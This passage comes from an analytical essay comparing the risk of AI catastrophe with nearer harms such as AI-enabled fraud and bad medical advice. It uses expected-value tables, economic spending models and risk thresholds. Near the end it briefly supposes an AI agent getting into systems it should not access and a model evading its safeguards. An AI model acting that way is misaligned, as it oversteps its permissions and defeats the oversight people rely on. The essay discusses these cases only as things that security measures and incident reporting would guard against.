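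| 1 in 100 | Dying in a car crash over a lifetime | Laws on seat belts and car safety |
| About 2 in a million | An asteroid at least a kilometre wide hitting the Earth in a given year | Publicly funded surveys |
| 1 in a million | Dying on a 500-mile drive or a 35-mile bicycle ride | Seat belts and helmets |
| 1 in 60 million | One vote deciding the election | Most eligible people vote |
| About 1 in a billion | A seat belt saving someone's life on a one-mile drive | Many people wear one anyway |

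A 1% chance is far too high to count as Pascalian. If a $300,000 house had a 1% chance of burning down this year, its owner would be foolish to refuse insurance that cost $1,000. Yet Wilkinson cites an experiment in which people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. He takes this as evidence that our intuitions about small probabilities are unreliable, including the intuition that fanaticism is absurd.

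People also often act on risks of about one in a million. In 1998 NASA set out to find 90% of the large asteroids that come near the Earth, and hardly anyone would call that fanatical. The search cost only a few million dollars a year. If an impact by one of them would kill a billion people, a yearly chance of two in a million means 2,000 expected deaths a year.

Common practice is a weaker guide when the probability is one in a billion, roughly the chance that wearing a seat belt on a one-mile drive saves a life. US government agencies value preventing a death at more than $10 million, so wearing the belt is worth about a cent, which is roughly the value of the few seconds it takes to fasten. Greaves and MacAskill doubt that people wear seat belts because of this calculation. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* also objects that fastening a seat belt takes almost no effort, while a fanatic would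 sacrifice any amount for a large enough prize. People's willingness to fasten one is therefore no evidence that they should give up their savings for an equally small chance.

A probability therefore isn't Pascalian just because it is small. Crash statistics support the figure for seat belts, and the small risk on each trip adds up to a real danger over many trips. No evidence supports the mugger's figure, and nothing suggests that accepting many such offers would ever make a reward likely.

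### Where AI estimates fall

Most published estimates of AI catastrophe are far above one in a million. The superforecasters put extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, or about 1 in 260, and the tournament experts put it at 3%, or about 1 in 33. Even Freitas-Groff's estimate of 0.005%, which comes from comparing AI with asteroids and other alleged threats, is 1 in 20,000. The main exception is the public's answer of 1 in 30 million in the follow-up survey. Anyone who accepts one of the higher figures can treat AI catastrophe as an ordinary serious risk without taking a position on fanaticism.

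The chance that one person's contribution prevents a catastrophe may be much smaller. As a cautious lower bound, Greaves and MacAskill suggest that $1 billion of careful spending would have a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing an existential catastrophe from AI. If the chance is proportional to the spending, a $100 million project has a 1 in 1 million chance, and a $10,000 donation has a 1 in 10 billion chance. Greaves and MacAskill concede that few everyday decisions rely on a probability that low.

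Tarsney objects to describing the donation this way, because the donor isn't choosing between certain extinction and a one-in-ten-billion chance of survival. If the risk of extinction is 10%, the donation lowers it to 9.99999999%, and both are substantial probabilities. Similarly, one vote slightly changes the chances of a candidate who might well win anyway. Tarsney argues that we should care about how things turn out, not about whether we personally made the difference. On that view, a rule that ignores improbable outcomes doesn't apply here, because the probability of extinction is about 10% whether or not the donor gives.

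The problem of dividing risks also applies here. If 100,000 people each decide that a $10,000 donation is too unlikely to matter, nobody provides the $1 billion. A commenter on *Some thoughts on fanaticism* replies that people can commit themselves to wearing a seat belt on every future trip but have little control over what other donors do. That is a fair reason for a donor to ask whether others are giving too, but it doesn't apply to a government that can spend the whole $1 billion itself.

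Uncertainty about a project's effect may give a donor a better reason to hesitate. The figure of one in ten billion comes from dividing a rough guess about the effect of $1 billion of spending, and nobody has measured the effect of either sum. Some projects could even raise the risk, for example by helping developers build powerful systems sooner. A donor who can't tell whether a project makes catastrophe more or less likely needs evidence about that more than a theory of tiny probabilities.

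## Comparing rare AI disasters with more probable harms

Most estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe are not tiny, so analysts can compare it with everyday harms using ordinary expected-value calculations. Working on the smaller harm can sometimes do more good.

### A worked comparison

Suppose AI has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2050, which is the expert panel's median forecast, and that the catastrophe would kill 820 million people, the smallest number that meets the definition. The expected loss is 0.02 × 820 million, or 16.4 million deaths. Suppose also that faulty medical advice from AI kills 10,000 people a year, a figure invented for this example. Over the 24 years from 2027 to 2050, that would be 240,000 deaths.

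The expected harm from the catastrophe is about 68 times as large. The two expected harms would be equal if the probability of catastrophe were 0.03%, because 0.0003 × 820 million is about 240,000.

Suppose a government can afford only one of two programmes that cost the same. A catastrophe programme would cut the 2% probability by a hundredth, to 1.98%, and save 164,000 lives in expectation. A medical programme would halve the deaths from bad advice and save 120,000. The catastrophe programme still saves more lives, but the 68-fold difference has shrunk to less than 1.5-fold. The next table changes one input at a time.

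| Change | Lives saved by the catastrophe programme | Lives saved by the medical programme |
|---|---|---|
| None | 164,000 | 120,000 |
| Catastrophe has a 1% chance | 82,000 | 120,000 |
| Catastrophe has a 5% chance | 410,000 | 120,000 |
| Catastrophe kills all 8.2 billion people | 1.64 million | 120,000 |
| Programme cuts the risk by a thousandth of itself | 16,400 | 120,000 |
| Programme cuts the risk by a tenth of itself | 1.64 million | 120,000 |
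| Bad advice kills 20,000 people a year | 164,000 | 240,000 |
| Medical programme prevents a tenth of the deaths | 164,000 | 24,000 |

Either halving the probability of catastrophe or doubling the number of medical deaths would reverse the choice. But the least certain input is the effect of the catastrophe programme. A hospital can run a trial of a medical programme, but nobody has measured how much any programme lowers the probability of an AI catastrophe. Reductions of a thousandth and a tenth are both defensible guesses, though they differ by a factor of 100.

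The effect is also easy to misstate. Gowers writes that if mathematicians can reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved is over eight million. That is right if 0.1% means a tenth of a percentage point, for example a fall from 10% to 9.9%. If it means a thousandth of a 10% risk, the expected number is about 820,000.

Someone who objects to deciding by expected value might still prefer the medical programme, because its benefit is almost certain and the catastrophe programme has only a 1 in 5,000 chance of preventing the disaster.

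### What online crime costs

Fraud and cybercrime are among the better-measured harms that AI already makes worse. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counts just over a million internet crime complaints in 2025, with losses of $20.9 billion, 26% more than the year before. About 22,000 of the complaints mentioned AI, and those victims lost $893 million. Fake investments accounted for $632 million of this, and the scammers often used AI-generated videos of celebrities, or chatbots that could hold thousands of different conversations at once.

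AI therefore appears in about 4% of reported losses. The true share is probably higher, because the FBI thinks many victims do not realise that a scammer used AI. Many victims also never report the crime. The Consumer Federation of America estimates that online scams and crimes cost Americans $148.2 billion in 2025 and that AI-enabled fraud cost them $6.3 billion, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). The $148.2 billion estimate is seven times the reported figure, so the size of this harm is uncertain even though it draws a million complaints a year.

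None of these figures measures how much AI added to the losses. A criminal who cloned a voice might have stolen the same money with an ordinary phone call. Forecasts for different speeds of AI progress come a little closer to isolating its effect. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that its median expert expects annual losses reported to the FBI to reach $46 billion in 2031 if AI progresses slowly and $70 billion if it progresses rapidly. The $24 billion difference is a forecast of what faster progress would add.

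Governments compare money with deaths using the *value of a statistical life*, which they derive from how much people will pay for small reductions in their risk of dying. At $10 million a life, a typical American figure, $893 million is equivalent to about 90 deaths a year and $6.3 billion to 630. The conversion is crude because it ignores the victims' distress and treats money that criminals keep as if it had been destroyed.

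### Feedback

Frequent harms let people learn which measures work. If a bank added a warning to its payment page and successful scams among its customers fell from 1,000 a month to 800, the bank would see the fall within a month or two. It could show the warning to only half its customers to check whether the warning was the cause. The FBI receives almost 3,000 complaints a day, so it can also spot a new type of scam quickly.

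The catastrophe programme can't be tested this way. Even if it cut the risk of a catastrophe by 2050 from 2% to 1%, the chance of reaching 2050 without one would rise only from 98% to 99%. Getting there without a catastrophe would be almost no evidence that the programme had worked, so a useless programme could keep its funding for decades.

Frequent harms have victims who complain, sue and vote, which gives companies and politicians a reason to act even if nobody calculates an expected loss. The future victims of a catastrophe can't apply this pressure, so governments have a reason to pay special attention to rare disasters. But the lack of feedback is also a reason to prefer programmes with checkable intermediate results, such as whether a model's safeguards withstand attack.

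Harford sees an advantage in forecasting smaller losses alongside the largest ones, because we can observe the smaller ones. As with power laws, the smaller losses are evidence about the larger risks only if both have the same causes.

### What economists would pay

Two economic analyses conclude that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes, even if they give no weight to future generations.

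Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, apply the method that American agencies use for road safety. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least five billion people, and they consider nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI together. They derive a risk of about 1.85% per decade from estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord. They propose a package of measures that would cost the United States less than $400 billion over ten years, and assume it would lower the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points.

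If the catastrophe would kill five people in nine, reducing its probability by 0.1 percentage points saves about 181,500 American lives in expectation. Shulman and Thornley value each life at $7 million, the bottom of the US Department of Transportation's range, and discount the total by 7% a year for ten years because agencies give less weight to later benefits. The result is $646 billion, well above the cost. With assumptions they consider more realistic, including a reduction of 0.5 percentage points, the benefits are over 20 times the cost.

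The package costs each American about $1,200 and lowers their risk of death by about 1 in 1,800. Many people would consider that a fair price if they believed the risk estimate. But Shulman and Thornley support the 0.1-point reduction mainly by calling it a low bar. On their cautious figures, the package would not be worthwhile if the true reduction were below 0.062 points.

Most of the package addresses other dangers. Shulman and Thornley allow up to $10 billion for AI safety and governance, and most of the rest goes to pandemic measures. Under the same cautious values, the AI spending would pay for itself if it lowered the risk of catastrophe by 1 in 65,000.

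Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, considers AI alone. The model includes a one-time risk that AI kills everyone, and its main case makes these assumptions:

- The risk is 1% over ten years if nobody spends anything to reduce it.
- Spending can remove at most half of the risk.
- Spending an entire year's national income would remove half of that removable part.
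- A life is worth $10 million, about 180 times what an average American consumes in a year.

The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of national income every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. The amount is so large because, if a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than annual income per head in the United States. Jones estimates that the country gave up about 4% of its income during the Covid-19 pandemic in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%, though he doesn't claim this was the right amount.

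Jones also ran the model 10 million times with different assumptions, including risks from 0% to 2%. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of national income. Spending at least 1% was worthwhile in 65% of the runs, but in a third of them the best amount was zero. In an interview with Gilson (2026), he said the right amount was far above current spending, and his modelling suggests at least 1% of national income, or more than $310 billion a year.

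The zeros come from runs in which the risk is low or spending does little to reduce it. Jones gives the example of a 0.1% risk, at which the best amount to spend in his main case is zero. Solving his equation shows that spending becomes worthwhile above a risk of about 0.24%. The expert panel's forecast is close to that. A 2% chance of a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity gives each person at least a 0.2% chance of dying in it, although over 24 years instead of ten.

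The two analyses make very different assumptions about how much risk spending can remove. Spending $400 billion would remove about 0.4% of the risk in Jones's main case, but more than 5% in Shulman and Thornley's cautious case. Pandemics may be cheaper to prevent than AI disasters, which could explain some of the twelvefold difference. Neither assumption is based on data about how safety spending affects the probability of catastrophe.

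### Limits on tolerable risk

A regulator can set a limit on risk that no operator may exceed, instead of comparing costs and benefits case by case. Such limits usually become stricter as the possible death toll rises. Dutch guidelines for hazardous industrial sites are an example.

| Deaths in one accident | Highest tolerable probability per site per year |
|---|---|
| 10 or more | 1 in 100,000 |
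| 100 or more | 1 in 10 million |
| 1,000 or more | 1 in a billion |

Under the guideline, the tolerable probability falls a hundredfold when the death toll rises tenfold, so one accident that kills 1,000 people counts as much worse than 100 accidents that kill ten each. Britain's safety regulator has used a looser standard, which treats the risk of a single accident killing 50 or more people as intolerable if its probability is above 1 in 5,000 a year.

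Extending these rules to the death of a tenth of humanity, which they were not designed to cover, shows how far AI forecasts exceed the risks normally allowed. If the British limit tightened only in proportion to the number of deaths, the limit for 820 million deaths would be 1 in 82 billion a year. The expert panel's estimate of 2% by 2050 works out at about 1 in 1,200 a year. As in the collider debate, a limit taken from ordinary safety rules may be too strict for anyone to prove they have met it, in which case a government would have to choose a looser limit and justify it.

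*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) describes the commitments that 16 AI companies signed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The companies agreed to define the point at which the risk from a model would be intolerable, but they could choose the definition themselves. In a separate declaration, 27 countries and the European Union also addressed thresholds.

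Most developers have since used *capability thresholds*, which require stronger safeguards once a model can do something dangerous, such as help a beginner make a weapon. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), from an industry body, gives the practical reason that capabilities are currently easier to measure than risks, but acknowledges that capability alone may not show how people will use a system after its release. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' policies, quotes a clause in which Meta commits to keeping risks "within acceptable levels" without giving a number.

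As of late 2026, no government or leading developer appears to have adopted a numerical limit on the yearly probability of mass death from AI. In principle, a regulator could set such a limit, use a model of the possible routes to disaster to work out which capabilities would breach it, and make those capabilities the thresholds. But nobody has a tested model of those routes.

Governments can still act without a number. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that on 12 June 2026 the US government used an export-control directive to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models. Its median expert forecast is a 50% chance that the US, UK or EU will restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. But a company can't design its next model to comply with a limit that governments set only case by case.

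### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Many critics think that talk of AI catastrophe draws attention away from present harms. *Big Bang, Low Bar* recounts that a 2023 editorial in *Nature* told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The House of Lords has warned that exaggerated fears for human existence must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*.

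In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether reading about existential risk distracts people from AI's immediate harms. They ran three survey experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, mostly in the United States and some in Britain. One group read five news items about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Other groups read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be.

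Reading about existential threats raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause them by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If the distraction theory were right, ratings of immediate harms should have fallen, but the rating of AI's capability to cause them rose by 0.18 points in the first experiment and showed no clear change in the third. Participants in every group also considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

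In the second experiment, however, people who had read about existential threats rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of hypotheses tested, and it did not recur in the larger third experiment. Hoes and Gilardi reasonably conclude that there is no consistent evidence that reading about existential threats distracts people from immediate harms.

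The experiments have limits, however. Participants read a few short items once and answered straight away, so the results may not hold for people who see headlines for months. They could also rate every danger highly, whereas a parliamentary committee with time for one inquiry or a foundation with one grant to award has to choose. Hoes and Gilardi did not measure budgets, legislation or researchers' choice of work. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same point and cites an argument that influential plans for governing AI can obscure documented harms.

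The distraction argument is therefore stronger when it is about institutions. Officials, experts and legislative time are scarce, and a dramatic danger can take up a large share of them. The people who lose out, such as workers in poor countries or loan applicants rejected by a biased system, may have little influence over how these resources are used. Companies may prefer a debate about future systems to rules on the products they sell now. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor add that a view of safety centred on extinction works against a broader one. Harford worries that AI also draws attention away from other dangers, including nuclear war and pandemics.

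*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) disputes one form of this argument, in which critics say that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms by increasing hype and investment. It argues that the release of ChatGPT could explain both the investment and the fear, that extra investment need not reduce attention to present harms, and that companies have shown strong concern about immediate harms that could damage their brands. These are good reasons to doubt that extinction talk is the cause, but they don't show how officials have spent their time. Finding that out would require comparing hearings, grants and staff numbers before and after the surge of interest in extinction.

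Even if money did move from present harms to catastrophe prevention, whether the move was right would depend on how much it reduced the risk. In the worked comparison, moving a budget from the medical programme to the catastrophe programme saves 44,000 more people in expectation if the risk falls by a hundredth, but over 100,000 fewer if it falls by a thousandth.

Talking about extinction may also fail to win support for preventing it. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that such talk has not produced sustained public mobilisation, and that concern about AI rises when messages are about nearer harms, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health. Campaigners who worry mainly about extinction might win more support by also talking about these nearer harms.

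### Measures that serve both aims

*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* argues that concern about one AI danger usually goes with concern about others. Some measures help with both rare disasters and more probable harms. A public system for reporting AI incidents would record fraud and bad medical advice, along with the near misses that analysts need to estimate the risk of something worse. Better computer security protects customers' data and makes it harder for criminals to steal a dangerous model or for an AI agent to get into systems it should not access.

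Preventing pandemics is the best-quantified example. Shulman and Thornley cite an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. If pandemics that bad happen about once a century, cutting the yearly risk from 1% to 0.8% is worth $32 billion a year, more than the measures they propose would cost. Those measures would also help against a disease that someone designed with AI, but the case for them doesn't depend on forecasting an unprecedented disaster.

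Reducing present harms might also make a catastrophe less likely. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the social and political damage from existing AI could worsen other threats to humanity. For instance, a country where nobody trusts official information would probably respond badly to a pandemic. The paper does not estimate the size of this effect.

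A measure that serves both aims can save fewer lives than one that serves only one. For example, a measure that prevented a tenth of the medical deaths and cut the catastrophe risk by 0.5% of its current level would save 24,000 + 82,000 = 106,000 lives, fewer than either specialised programme would save at the same cost.

Preventing rare AI disasters sometimes conflicts with other aims. Limits on releasing models for anyone to download might keep dangerous capabilities from terrorists, but they would also take useful tools away from small companies and researchers. Narayanan and Kapoor use this example to show that a safety rule can burden some groups more than others. Slowing AI development gives people more time to make it safe, but also delays any medical advances it would bring. A small incident-reporting team that investigates every fraud complaint will have little time for a rare report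 of a model evading its safeguards.

### Finding the number that changes the decision

People who disagree about the probability of catastrophe can find the *break-even* probability, at which two options are equally good. They then need to ask only whether the true probability is above or below it. This is an alternative to Karger's advice to try each side's forecast in turn.

In the worked comparison, the catastrophe programme saves p × r × 820 million lives, where p is the probability of catastrophe and r is the share of that risk the programme removes. The medical programme saves 120,000 lives. The two programmes save the same number of lives when p × r is about 0.000146, so the break-even probability depends on r.

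| Share of the risk removed | Break-even probability of catastrophe by 2050 |
|---|---|
| A tenth | 0.15% |
| A hundredth | 1.5% |
| A thousandth | 15% |

If the programme would remove a tenth of the risk, it is the better choice under both of the panel's forecasts, 1% with slow AI progress and 5% with rapid progress. Two officials who disagree about the speed of progress can therefore both approve it. If it would remove only a thousandth, both should choose the medical programme. Their disagreement affects the decision only in the middle case, where the break-even point is between 1% and 5%.

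The table also shows where more research would help. If the two officials do not know whether the programme would remove a tenth of the risk or a thousandth, finding out would settle the choice for both of them. Another survey that moved the forecast from 2% to 3% would not change their choice in either case.
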